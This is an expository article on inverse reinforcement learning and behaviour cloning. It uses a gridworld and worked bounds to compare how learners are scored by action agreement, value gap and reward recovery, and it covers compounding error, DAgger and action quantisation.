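# Imitation accuracy, task performance and reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

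## What does it mean to learn a task from an expert, and how is success measured?

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the learner, learns a task by observing an expert who can already do it. The expert is usually a person, such as a driver or a helicopter pilot, but can also be an existing control program. Some methods copy the expert's actions directly, while others infer what the expert was trying to achieve and then plan towards that goal. Inferring goals from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

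People demonstrate tasks because it is hard to write the goal down as a formula. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car in front, stays clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A formula would need an exact weight for each of these, and although Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, they did not believe they could specify the weights with confidence. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, add that a robot can exploit a badly chosen formula in undesirable ways, and that learning by trial and error on real hardware may be costly or unsafe. They also note that trial and error may work better than demonstration when a good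 simulator is available, and that an inconsistent expert is a poor model to imitate.

### The vocabulary, on a small grid

Most work in the field describes a task as a Markov decision process, a model of decisions made one step at a time. In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a 10-by-10 grid and has to reach the top-right corner.

Each cell is a *state*, so there are 100 of them. In each state the agent has four *actions*: up, down, left and right. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of the next state, given the present state and action. In the plain version of the grid, every move succeeds, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. Abbeel and Ng ran experiments on a 128 by 128 grid, where a move failed 30 per cent of the time and the agent moved at random instead. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption, which holds in both grids, that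 the next state depends only on the agent's present state and action, not on how it got there.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, and the agent aims for a high total. In the grid, every move has a reward of −1 and the run ends at the goal, so the best strategy is to reach the goal in as few moves as possible. The shortest route takes 18 moves, nine right and nine up in any order, for a total of −18.

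A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. Suppose the expert's policy is to go right until the last column and then go up. On the way, the expert has to choose an action in 18 cells.

Many tasks have no natural end, so their total reward could grow without limit. A *discount factor*, written γ and set between 0 and 1, prevents this by shrinking later rewards. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, the expert's total in the grid would change from −18 to about −8.5. Runs in the grid end when the agent reaches the goal, so γ can stay at 1 there.

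The *value* of a policy π from a state *s*, written V, is the total reward that the agent can expect if it starts in *s* and follows π:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The *action-value* Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a particular action now, regardless of π, and follows π from then on.

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P stands for the dynamics. Take a cell in the middle of the grid, ten moves from the goal. Under the expert's policy V is −10. A step left costs one move and leaves the agent eleven moves away, so Q for "left" is −12. The difference, V(s) − Q(s, a), is the *cost of a deviation*, and here it is 2. A step up from the same cell leads to a place nine moves from the goal, so its Q is −10 and the deviation costs nothing, although the expert would have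 gone right.

### What each method takes in and gives out

A demonstration records the sequence of states the expert visits, usually with the action taken in each. One demonstration in the grid consists of 18 pairs of cell and move. It contains no rewards, so an observer sees the expert go right nine times and up nine times and has to work out that moves are penalized. Three families of methods start from such recordings.

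| Method | Takes in | Gives out | Needs the dynamics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Recorded states with the expert's actions | A policy | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations (or the expert's whole policy) and the task without its reward | A reward function that explains the behaviour | Yes, or a chance to try actions out |
| Apprenticeship learning by way of IRL | Demonstrations, the task without its reward, and a list of features that may matter | A policy that does about as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward | Yes, or a chance to try actions out |

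Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning, the technique used to teach a program to label photographs, with the state in place of the photograph and the action in place of the label. It needs no access to the environment, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. IRL does need access, because a reward function explains an action only by comparison with the alternatives. To see that "−1 per move" explains a step to the right, one has to know that a step to the left would have led away from the goal. Apprenticeship learning needs access for this reason and also to find a good policy for each reward function it considers. Abbeel and Ng assume that a reinforcement learning algorithm is available to find the best policy for a given reward. Their method looks for a policy whose feature expectations (the discounted totals of things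 like collisions or time in the middle lane) match the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng use "apprenticeship learning" for any learning from an expert, including cloning. In the table, the term refers only to what their own algorithm achieves.

IRL returns a reward function and behaviour cloning returns a policy, but the reward function need not contain any more information than the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for a common variant of IRL in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random, in addition to its reward. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that any given cloned policy assigns to it, scaled to the size of the bonus, then that policy is the best one under the reward. IRL that searches over all rewards of this form is therefore equivalent to cloning, and can add something only if the candidate rewards are restricted further, for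 instance to weighted sums of a few features.

### How the problem arose

Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), one use he had in mind was building computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose reward functions are hard to specify by hand.

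Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms two years later in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They characterised every reward function for which a given policy is optimal, then derived three procedures. Two require the expert's complete policy, one for rewards listed state by state and the other for rewards built from features. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is the realistic case. All three face reward ambiguity, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since it makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible, which they could find efficiently by linear programming.

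In 2004, Abbeel and Ng changed the aim from recovering the expert's reward to performing nearly as well as the expert under that unknown reward. They kept IRL as a step inside the algorithm but promised only this level of performance, conceding that the algorithm might never recover the reward itself. A method can therefore perform the task well without inferring the correct reward, so it matters a good deal whether an evaluation measures task performance or reward recovery.

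### Three ways to keep score

Arora and Doshi divide the applications of IRL into two groups. In the first, a machine learns from an expert in order to act with the expert's preferences, as when helicopters learned advanced manoeuvres from a human operator. In the second, a machine learns about another agent in order to predict its behaviour, such as the route a taxi will take or where a pedestrian will step next. A car merging into traffic needs to predict what the driver alongside will do, and being able to drive equally well in a different way would not help it do that.

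Anyone with this second purpose will want high *action agreement*, the share of states in which the learner picks the expert's action. Arora and Doshi describe a version that counts how many of the demonstrated state-action pairs the learned policy reproduces. The measure is simple and doesn't require knowing the true reward. But it weights every state equally, and Arora and Doshi object that a single wrong action in a crucial state may ruin the task while barely lowering the percentage.

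A figure for action agreement is hard to interpret without knowing which states it covers. Abbeel and Ng's experiments included a crude baseline, "mimic the expert", which repeats the expert's action in any state where it has seen the expert and acts at random elsewhere. After one demonstration in the 10 by 10 grid, this learner agrees with the expert in all 18 cells that the expert visited. Over all 99 cells other than the goal, agreement averages only about 39 per cent, because in the remaining 81 the learner picks the expert's action one time in four. Agreement over the states that the learner itself visits depends on whether moves can fail. If they never fail, the learner stays on the expert's route and always agrees with the expert, but if they sometimes fail, it drifts into cells it has never seen, and its agreement falls towards one in four the longer it stays there.

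Which states to count depends on the use. Someone predicting a person cares about the states that person visits. Someone deploying the learner should care about the states the learner will reach, and someone who intends to start it from arbitrary positions has reason to look at all states. More refined measures involve the same choice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare the probabilities of whole runs under the expert and the learner using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Both agents face the same dynamics, so the dynamics terms cancel, leaving the disagreement between their action probabilities, added up over the states the expert visits.

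For someone automating a task, the natural measure is the *value gap*, which is the expert's value minus the learner's, both under the true reward. A learner that needs 22 moves to cross the grid has a gap of 4. One that goes up first and then right has a gap of zero, even though it differs from the expert in most cells. The gap can also be negative. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to earn a high total reward, so the expert may make unnecessary moves that a learner could avoid. Measuring action agreement would count those improvements as errors.

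Arora and Doshi choose a measure of this kind, the difference between the two policies' values, as the best test of IRL. But calculating it requires the true reward, which is missing when people resort to demonstrations. Researchers can calculate it in test problems they design themselves, but elsewhere they use substitutes such as the rate of completed tasks. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) describes a newer substitute, models that score progress or completion directly from observations such as video. Researchers can use such scores to evaluate a run without requiring the learner to behave as the demonstrator did.

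The third measure is *how close the inferred reward is to the true one*. It matters to someone who wants to learn what a person wants or, in Ng and Russell's example, what a natural system is optimising. A biologist studying foraging would want to know the animal's reward, and would not need a program that forages as well as the animal does.

However, it is hard to define how close two reward functions are. Arora and Doshi give two reasons why adding up the differences between them fails as a measure. First, a large difference may not change the agent's behaviour. A reward of −50 per move is far from −1 per move, yet it leads to the same routes across the grid. Second, a small difference can stop the agent from completing the task. Suppose the inferred reward is correct everywhere except in one cell halfway across, where entering gives +2 instead of −1. An agent that steps out of that cell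 and back in gains 1 every two moves, so it will do this for ever and never reach the goal.

Recent work therefore weights errors in the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour weight errors in the reward's parameters by how sharply they change the fit to the expert's behaviour, so an error that doesn't affect behaviour has zero weight. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights reward errors by a distribution over states and actions, and reports them separately from the value lost when the learner acts in a new environment.

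Other papers use the term more loosely. Under the heading "Reward Recovery", *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) reports success rates in a maze and the number of subtasks completed in a simulated kitchen. For two harder manipulation tasks, it checks whether the learned reward distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. These are sensible tests of whether a reward is useful, but they cannot establish that the learner has found the expert's reward, because a reward of −50 per move would pass all of them in the grid.

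## Can an agent perform almost perfectly while choosing different actions from the expert?

Yes, in the 10 by 10 grid, the learner that goes up first and then right has a value gap of zero, although it usually chooses a different action from the expert, who goes right first. The two choose the same action in only 18 of the 99 cells other than the goal, so action agreement over all cells is 18 per cent. Nine of these cells are in the last column, where both go up, and nine are in the top row, where both go right. Over the 18 cells of the expert's route, agreement is 50 per cent, because the learner would also go up the last column but would go up instead of right in the nine cells along the bottom row.

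In a grid, counting moves settles the matter. For other tasks there is a short theorem that puts a price on each disagreement.

### The price of a disagreement

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity now called the performance difference lemma. They wanted to know how far the policy found by their reinforcement learning algorithm could fall short of the best one, a problem that involved no demonstrator. But the identity holds for any two policies and any distribution of starting states, so it also applies to an expert's policy and a learner's.

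Let V and Q be the expert's, so that V(s) − Q(s, a) is the cost of a deviation. The learner starts in s₀, visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and takes the actions a₀, a₁, a₂. Then

V_expert(s₀) − V_learner(s₀) = E[ Σ γ^t ( V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t) ) ],

where the sum runs over all steps *t* from 0 onwards.

The proof takes a few lines. By definition, Q(s_t, a_t) is the expected value of r_t + γV(s_{t+1}), where r_t is the reward at step *t*. On average, then, the cost at step *t* is V(s_t) − r_t − γV(s_{t+1}). Multiplying each cost by γ^t and adding them up gives

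[V(s₀) − r₀ − γV(s₁)] + [γV(s₁) − γr₁ − γ²V(s₂)] + [γ²V(s₂) − γ²r₂ − γ³V(s₃)] + …

Each V after the first appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. This leaves V(s₀) − (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …). The sum in parentheses is the total that the learner collects, and its average is the learner's value. The last leftover term must also vanish, which it does if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, or if every run ends at a goal where V is zero, as in the grid. Kakade and Langford state the same result with the opposite sign, in terms of the "advantage" Q − V, and scale all values by 1 − γ.

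A disagreement with the expert adds only the reward lost through that deviation to the performance gap, and only if the learner reaches the state where it occurs. If the expert never randomises, the term is zero wherever the learner picks the expert's action. The number of disagreements affects the formula only through these losses.

The formula is exact even when the learner deviates nine times in a row, as it does in the grid. Each term assumes an immediate return to the expert's policy, but every further deviation adds its own term, measured from the state the learner has reached by then. In the first column, the learner steps up nine times where the expert would have gone right. None of these steps lengthens the route, because the expert would need one move fewer from the cell above. A learner that wanders and needs 22 moves must have taken two steps away from the goal, each adding 2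 moves, which gives the gap of 4. Walking into the outer wall adds 1 move.

A cost can also be negative, because the lemma doesn't require the expert to be optimal. An expert that starts by going up, right and down, then continues along the bottom row, takes 20 moves. A learner that steps right at the start and then follows the expert takes 18, so its one deviation has a cost of −2.

### Ties

The simplest cause of harmless disagreement is that two actions are equally good. In the grid, "up" and "right" both bring the goal one move closer in all 81 cells outside the last column and the top row. There are 48,620 shortest routes from corner to corner, the number of ways to arrange nine moves right and nine moves up. There are far more optimal policies, because a policy specifies an action in every cell and not just along one route. With two optimal actions in each of the 81 cells, there are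 2⁸¹ such policies, about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Their agreement with the expert ranges from 18 to 100 per cent, and they all have a value gap of zero.

The same freedom exists in any task whose parts can come in any order, such as laying a table.

Ties are a particular problem when evaluating inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) by action agreement. A planner uses the reward function that IRL produces to choose actions, and nothing makes it break ties as the expert did. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), points out that the planner's policy may differ from the expert's because the estimated reward may not be the true one. In the grid, the policy would probably differ even if the reward were correct. A planner that uses the true reward of −1 per move and tosses a coin in each tied cell will agree with the expert in 58.5 of the 99 cells on average, or 59 per cent. On the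 expert's own route, the average is 13.5 of 18 cells.

An agent's agreement with the expert can fall to zero without any loss in performance. Suppose a lift has two call buttons side by side, wired to the same circuit, and the expert always presses the left one. A learner that always presses the right one never agrees with the expert in any state, but its lift arrives just as soon. One could create the same situation in any task by giving every action a duplicate with a different name. Action agreement therefore depends partly on how an engineer labels the actions, while the value gap doesn't.

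### Deviations that cost little

Exact ties between actions are common in puzzles but rare in physical tasks, where one action is usually at least slightly better than another. When the difference is small, an agent can choose the worse action and still perform almost as well as the expert.

The grid shows this if the bottom row and last column are paved and each move that starts from an unpaved cell costs 1.01 instead of 1. The expert's action is then the only optimal one in every cell, and its route, which is entirely paved, still costs 18. The learner that goes up first makes one move from a paved cell and 17 from unpaved ones, for a total of 18.17. It still agrees with the expert in only 18 per cent of all cells, but its route costs just 0.17 more than the expert's, a difference of less than 1 per cent.

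The lemma splits the loss into a contribution from each step. Going up from the starting corner adds 0.09, because an expert taking over from the cell above would have to make nine moves over unpaved ground on its way to the last column. Each of the next eight steps up adds 0.01. The learner and the expert choose the same actions along the top row, so those steps add nothing, and the total loss is 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17.

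If each of the learner's actions loses at most ε in value relative to the expert's action, the value gap is at most ε/(1 − γ), or Tε in an undiscounted task of T steps, however often the learner and expert disagree. For example, an expert that receives a reward of 1 per step has a value of 100 when γ = 0.99. A learner that chooses a different action at every step, losing 0.01 each time, has a value of 99.

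With continuous actions, nearly all disagreement with the expert may have little effect on performance. Suppose a learner steers 0.3 degrees wider than the expert. If the experimenters round steering angles to the nearest degree, the two will agree about seven times in ten. If they round to the nearest tenth, the two will never agree, although the learner drives identically in both cases. The percentage of matching actions therefore means little without the size of the mismatches. Even the size is only a proxy for their effect on performance, since an error of 0.3 degrees is harmless on an empty motorway but may scrape a door in a narrow garage.

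### States the learner never reaches

The lemma's sum covers only the states that the learner visits, so the actions it would take in other states don't affect the value gap, however bad they are.

Another learner in the plain grid copies the expert along the bottom row and up the last column, but goes left in the remaining 81 cells. Like the learner that goes up first, it agrees with the expert in 18 of 99 cells and has a value gap of zero from the starting corner. The two learners perform differently when a run starts off the expert's route. Going up and then right is a shortest route from any cell, but the learner that copied the expert's route, if placed in the top row one step short of the goal, goes left to the opposite wall and stays there. With γ = 0.9, its value from that cell is −10, against −1 for the expert.

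So a learner that has mastered the whole grid and one that can follow only a single path can both score 18 per cent. Measuring agreement along the expert's route ranks them the wrong way round, with 50 per cent for the learner that is optimal everywhere and 100 per cent for the other. Moves that sometimes fail could harm the second learner as much as a new starting point, by pushing it off its path into the other 81 cells.

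This is difficult for an evaluator to apply, because recordings of the expert cover the states the expert visits, while the lemma requires the states the learner visits. In the plain grid, the routes of the expert and the up-first learner share only the start and the goal, so the demonstration contains nothing about 17 of the 18 cells in which this learner has to act. To find out whether the learner's choices are harmless, the evaluator has to know the reward and the dynamics, or run the learner and measure the result.

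The expert's states are a fair substitute only while the learner stays close to the expert. Kakade and Langford have a second theorem that makes this precise. It concerns a policy that follows a given policy at each step with probability 1 − α and some other policy with probability α. If the given policy is the expert's, the theorem amounts to

value gap ≤ α/(1 − γ) × [ C + 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ].

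Here C is the average cost of the other policy's actions over the states that the expert visits, and ε is the largest average cost or gain from that policy's actions in any one state. The part of the bound with C covers only the expert's states. The rest allows for compounding error, the loss that grows because one mistake leads the learner to unfamiliar states. With γ = 0.9, C = 0.1 and ε = 1, a learner that departs from the expert 1 per cent of the time loses at most about 0.027. If it departs 10 per cent of the time, the bound is about 1.05, roughly forty times as large, and nearly all of it comes from the allowance for compounding error.

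### Rewards that make every deviation expensive

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* also uses the value lost by deviating from the expert to choose among the many reward functions that explain the expert's policy. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the criterion for the case where the whole policy is known. The difference between the Q-value of the expert's action and that of the next-best action is summed over all states. The chosen reward function maximizes this sum minus a penalty on the total size of the rewards, with a cap on the size of any single reward.

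This criterion assumes that the expert's choices were never arbitrary, but in the grid they often were. Under the true reward of −1 per move, the next-best action is just as good as the expert's in the 81 tied cells and worse by 1 in each of the other 18, where the least harmful mistake is to walk into the wall. These differences sum to 18. For the paved grid, with rewards scaled down so that the lowest reward for a move is also −1, the sum is about 19.1, and the penalty on large rewards is slightly smaller as well. Other rewards may score higher still, but the false reward scores higher than the true one because paving makes going right first, which was only the expert's habit, better than the alternative.

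A planner that uses the false reward then has no ties to break and matches the expert's action in all 99 cells, whereas a planner that uses the true reward matches it in 59 per cent on average. The value gap is zero for both. Action agreement therefore ranks the false reward above the true one here, and the value gap does not distinguish them, so neither can replace a direct measure of reward recovery.

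Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories instead compares the values of policies. As Fischer describes it, the algorithm estimates the value of the expert's policy from the starting state, does the same for a growing list of other policies, and looks for feature weights that give the expert's policy a higher value than the others. Wherever another policy beats the expert's, the shortfall counts double. The algorithm doesn't compare single actions, so a policy that reached the same total through different actions would tie with the expert's.

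### When disagreement does matter

The lemma also marks out the tasks in which low agreement and high performance cannot go together. Suppose that in every state the learner visits, the expert's action is the only best one and any other costs at least *c* and at most *C*. Let N be the expected number of disagreements along the learner's run, discounted in the same way as rewards. Then

cN ≤ value gap ≤ CN.

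In a corridor one cell wide, the only useful move is forwards. Walking into a wall wastes one move and stepping back wastes two, so a learner that averages three wrong actions per run loses between 3 and 6 moves per run on average. Conversely, if its value gap is only 0.5 moves, it disagrees with the expert at most once every two runs on average. Near-perfect performance in this task therefore requires near-perfect agreement, as long as agreement is measured in the states the learner itself visits.

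Both conditions are necessary. The paved grid has a unique best action in every cell, but disagreeing with the expert there still reduces performance only slightly because *c* is only 0.01. A large penalty for disagreement in a few states isn't enough either, if the learner agrees with the expert in those states and differs elsewhere. A driver who stops at every red light can choose different lanes from the instructor for most of the journey and still drive well.

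Sometimes the task is to reproduce the expert's behaviour, as when a merging car has to predict what the driver alongside will do. In the lemma, the true reward is then 1 for each action that matches the expert's and 0 for any other. With γ = 0.9, the expert's value is 10 in every state. A mismatch followed by a return to the expert's policy has a value of 9, so each deviation lowers the value by exactly 1, and the value gap equals the discounted number of disagreements. Along the expert's own route, the up-first policy would predict half of the expert's moves correctly, no better than guessing between "up" and "right".

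In intermediate cases, matching the expert isn't the aim, but other people rely on it. Driving on the left is as good as driving on the right when the road is empty, but in traffic the learner's deviation from the expert leads to a collision. If the model of the task leaves out the other cars, the two sides will still appear equally good. A disagreement that looks harmless may therefore be harmful if the reward or dynamics used to evaluate it are wrong.

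## Can an agent match the expert's actions closely and still fail?

A learner can agree with the expert in 99 per cent of the states that the expert visits and still lose more than a third of the reward. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps and pays 1 point per step until the first mistake, then nothing, like driving along a mountain road with no barrier. The expert makes no mistakes and earns 100. The learner picks a wrong action 1 per cent of the time, independently at each step, so the probability that it is still on the road after *t* steps is 0.99^t. Its expected total is

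0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 62.8,

which leaves a value gap of 37.2.

On a gentler road, a mistake lowers the score by 1 point, and the learner can undo it before the next step. The learner makes one mistake per run on average, so the value gap between it and the expert is 1 point. On both roads, the learner chooses the same action as the expert in 99 per cent of the states the expert visits.

### How one mistake leads to more

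On the mountain road, a single mistake is enough to cause failure, but in other tasks one mistake makes the next more likely. A cloned policy is accurate in states like those in the expert's recordings, but a mistake may take it to a state that no recording contains. It hasn't been trained on such states, so it may well make a second mistake and move further from anything the expert did. Supervised learning normally assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Cloning breaks this assumption because the policy's own actions determine which states it reaches next.

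Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it for a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. If the learner's error rate is ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits, then

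value gap ≤ T²ε.

The square follows from a short argument. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states as the expert and loses nothing. Over T steps, the expert visits an average of Tε states where the learner would err, so the probability that the learner makes any mistake is at most Tε. A mistake can lose at most the whole reward of T points, so the expected loss is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

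For 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, the bound is 100, which is the entire reward, so it is no help. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the bound is 10, while the actual loss on the mountain road is 4.9. If the road is twice as long, at the same error rate, the bound rises to 40 and the loss to 18.8, nearly four times as much.

No one can improve the bound without further assumptions, because some learners reach it. Suppose a learner errs 10 per cent of the time in the first step and never afterwards. Its average error rate over 100 steps is only 0.1 per cent, but it loses all 100 points in one run out of ten, or 10 points on average. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) from sequence prediction, where each output serves as an input for the next. A program that errs 1 per cent of the time when given the correct previous output makes about 29 mistakes in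 a sequence of 100 when it has to use its own.

### What a mistake costs depends on recovery

Swapping the two policies in the performance difference lemma gives a form that covers the expert's states instead of the learner's. Let V_L and Q_L be the learner's value and action-value, and let s_t and a_t be the states and actions in the expert's run. Without discounting,

V_expert(s₀) − V_learner(s₀) = E[ Σ ( Q_L(s_t, a_t) − V_L(s_t) ) ].

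Each term is the amount the learner would gain if the expert chose one action for it and the learner then took over again. The term is zero wherever the two choose the same action. The value gap is therefore the expected number of mistakes on the expert's states times the average value lost per mistake, which depends on what the learner does afterwards.

On the mountain road, a mistake in the first step loses the learner 63.4 points, the amount it could have expected to earn from a correct first step onwards. A mistake in the last step loses 1 point. The average loss per mistake across all 100 steps is 37.2 points, and the learner makes one mistake per 100 of the expert's states, so the value gap is 37.2. On the gentler road, every mistake loses 1 point, so the same error rate gives a gap of 1.

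*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) derives a general bound from this form of the lemma. If the learner's Q always lies between 0 and B, the value gap is at most B times the expected number of mistakes on the expert's states. B is at most T in these tasks, so Ross and Bagnell's bound follows.

A mistake may lose many points even if the expert could easily recover from it. Imagine a third road with a grass verge. A mistake loses 1 point and puts the car on the verge. Each step there earns a point only if the driver steers back, which returns the car to the road immediately, so the expert would lose only 1 point per mistake. But the expert never drove on the verge, so the recordings don't show how to leave it. A cloned policy that drives straight on there earns nothing for the rest of the run, and its value gap is again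 37.2.

Ross and colleagues have a second bound that shows what would help. Let ε now be the error rate over the states that the learner itself visits, and let *u* be the largest cost of a deviation, which assumes that the expert takes over afterwards. Then

value gap ≤ uTε.

On the road with the verge, *u* is 1, so a learner that is 99 per cent accurate in the states it visits loses at most 1 point. On the mountain road, *u* is 100, and the new bound is no better than T²ε. In general, *u* stays small when the expert can return to its usual states within a few steps, a property called "recoverability".

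### Asking the expert about the learner's states

To use the second bound, a learner has to be accurate in the states it visits, but those states aren't known until after training. Ross and Bagnell's first solution was to train a separate policy for each time step. The policy for step 10, for example, learns from the states that the policies for steps 1 to 9 reach. This is impractical for long tasks because every step needs its own policy and training can't stop early.

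Ross and colleagues replaced this with DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which trains a single policy in rounds:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner runs its current policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. The learner adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
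5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for many rounds, the experimenters keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds the expert can also take control at random moments. Otherwise poor early policies may fill the data with states that a better policy would never reach.

The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning, which studies programs that make a choice in each round before they learn how that choice will score. Here the choice is a policy, and its score is its error on the states that it visits. For suitable error measures, choosing whatever would have done best in all earlier rounds is a good strategy. Over many rounds, the average error approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight, which Ross and colleagues write as ε_N. At least one round must have produced a policy no worse than the average. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to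 uT, there is therefore a policy with

value gap ≤ uTε_N + a constant.

The theorem requires an error measure that is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point) and never smaller than the rate of disagreement. It also assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few, the number of rounds needed grows to the order of u²T². ε_N is small only if some policy of the kind being trained can imitate the expert over all the collected states, including those that poor early policies reached. On the mountain road DAgger still has no useful guarantee, because *u* is as large as the whole task and advice about what to do after the fall comes too late to prevent it.

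Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a person demonstrating the steering on a track from which the kart could fall. When a policy was trained only on the person's laps, more data did not make the kart fall less often, because most laps were alike and few showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of training per round, the kart no longer fell. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so its recordings had no examples of getting free. DAgger added those states to the training data, and Mario travelled about 3,000 units on average through stages about 4,250 units long.

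DAgger helped less in handwriting recognition, where a mistake affects only one part of the next input, the previous letter. A model trained with ordinary supervised learning identified 83.6 per cent of letters correctly, and one trained with DAgger identified 85.5 per cent.

### Actions on a continuous scale

Both bounds count mistakes, so they are of little use for continuous actions such as steering angles. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a program can learn a function from *n* exact examples with an average error of about 1/n and still have no chance of predicting a new value exactly. Its error rate ε is then 100 per cent, which makes the T²ε bound useless.

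The expert-state lemma still applies when error is measured instead as the distance between the learner's action and the expert's. If changing an action by a distance *d* changes the learner's Q by at most L × d, the value gap is at most L times the total distance between their actions over the expert's run. However, L depends on how the learner reacts to its own small errors, and it can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

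Simchowitz and colleagues show that this can happen even in stable systems. In their family of tasks, the dynamics and the expert's policy are smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die away exponentially with or without the expert in control. The learner does not know the dynamics and cannot practise or ask the expert questions. With enough data, it can reduce its error on the expert's states to any small level ε. They call a policy "simple" if it is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same randomness, if any, in every state. For every algorithm that returns a simple policy, at least one task in the family leads to a loss during execution proportional to 1.05^T × ε, up to a fixed ceiling, where T is the number of steps. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 at 100 steps and over 17,000 at 200.

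The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has a state with two coordinates, and near the resting point the demonstrations show only how the expert responds to the second. Copying that response removes a link between the coordinates that had helped to keep one of the systems stable. An error in the first coordinate is then multiplied at every step by

1 + μ + a in one system, and −(1 − μ/4) + a in the other,

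where μ is a constant between 0 and ½ and *a* is the strength of the learner's own response to the error. The error shrinks in the first system only if *a* is below −μ, and in the other only if *a* is above −μ/4, so no single response works for both. With μ = ½, the best compromise multiplies the size of the error by about 1.19 per step, or 31 times in 20 steps. Doing nothing would be safe in either system, but a learner that does nothing fails to imitate the expert in the demonstrated states.

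In experiments on a task built this way, the policy's error on held-out expert data fell during training while its error when it was run rose, so anyone choosing a policy by its accuracy on the expert's states would have picked a worse one.

A policy that isn't simple can avoid the problem in at least some of these systems. Suppose an error *x* becomes either 2x or −2x at the next step, before the learner's correction, and the learner doesn't know which. If it adds 2x at one step and subtracts twice the new error at the next, one of the two corrections removes the error. A learner with a memory could instead work out the sign from how the state changed after its last action. In the experiments, committing to several actions at once ("action chunking") avoided the exponential growth. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, also did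 better than ordinary cloning. Simchowitz and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

The theorem restricts the policy that an algorithm returns, not how the algorithm finds it, so it also covers IRL without further access to the environment. More varied demonstrations can help, for example if the expert adds noise to its actions. When the expert's control is stable and its states are spread widely enough in every direction, the loss from plain cloning is at most proportional to the number of steps T times the error on the expert's states. Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems with many state coordinates in which disturbances grow without control. In these systems, the loss grows like 2^T for any policy learned from demonstrations alone, whether simple or not.

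### Rounding the actions

Many robot controllers use architectures from language models, which choose from a finite list of symbols. The controllers' designers therefore round, or quantise, each continuous action to one of a finite number of values. This makes exact agreement possible again but adds a rounding error that more data cannot remove.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analyse how far this error can spread. Let ε_q be the average rounding error on the expert's states, *n* the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies from which the learner chooses. If the expert randomises its actions, then with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

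value gap ≤ T √( log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + T²ε_q.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- Disturbances to the expert's run die away exponentially.
- The expert's rounded policy is among the policies that the learner considers.
- A small change of state changes the action probabilities of each candidate policy only slightly.

Under the last assumption, a learner slightly off course still tends to act as it would on course. Deterministic experts usually violate this assumption, because their rounded action jumps from one value to the next at some threshold. For these experts, Cao and Xie use a weaker condition that ignores jumps of about the width of a rounding bin. The part of the loss that depends on *n* then falls to T log(|Π|/δ)/n. The term that grows with T² disappears if the expert's action also changes slowly enough with the state.

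The method of rounding also matters. Fixed bins limit the error for every possible action. A program trained to choose the rounded values may keep the average error low on the expert's states but leave large errors elsewhere. Cao and Xie construct a stable task in which the average error on the expert's states is of order ε_q, yet the rounded version of the expert's policy loses a fixed share of the total reward, however small ε_q is.

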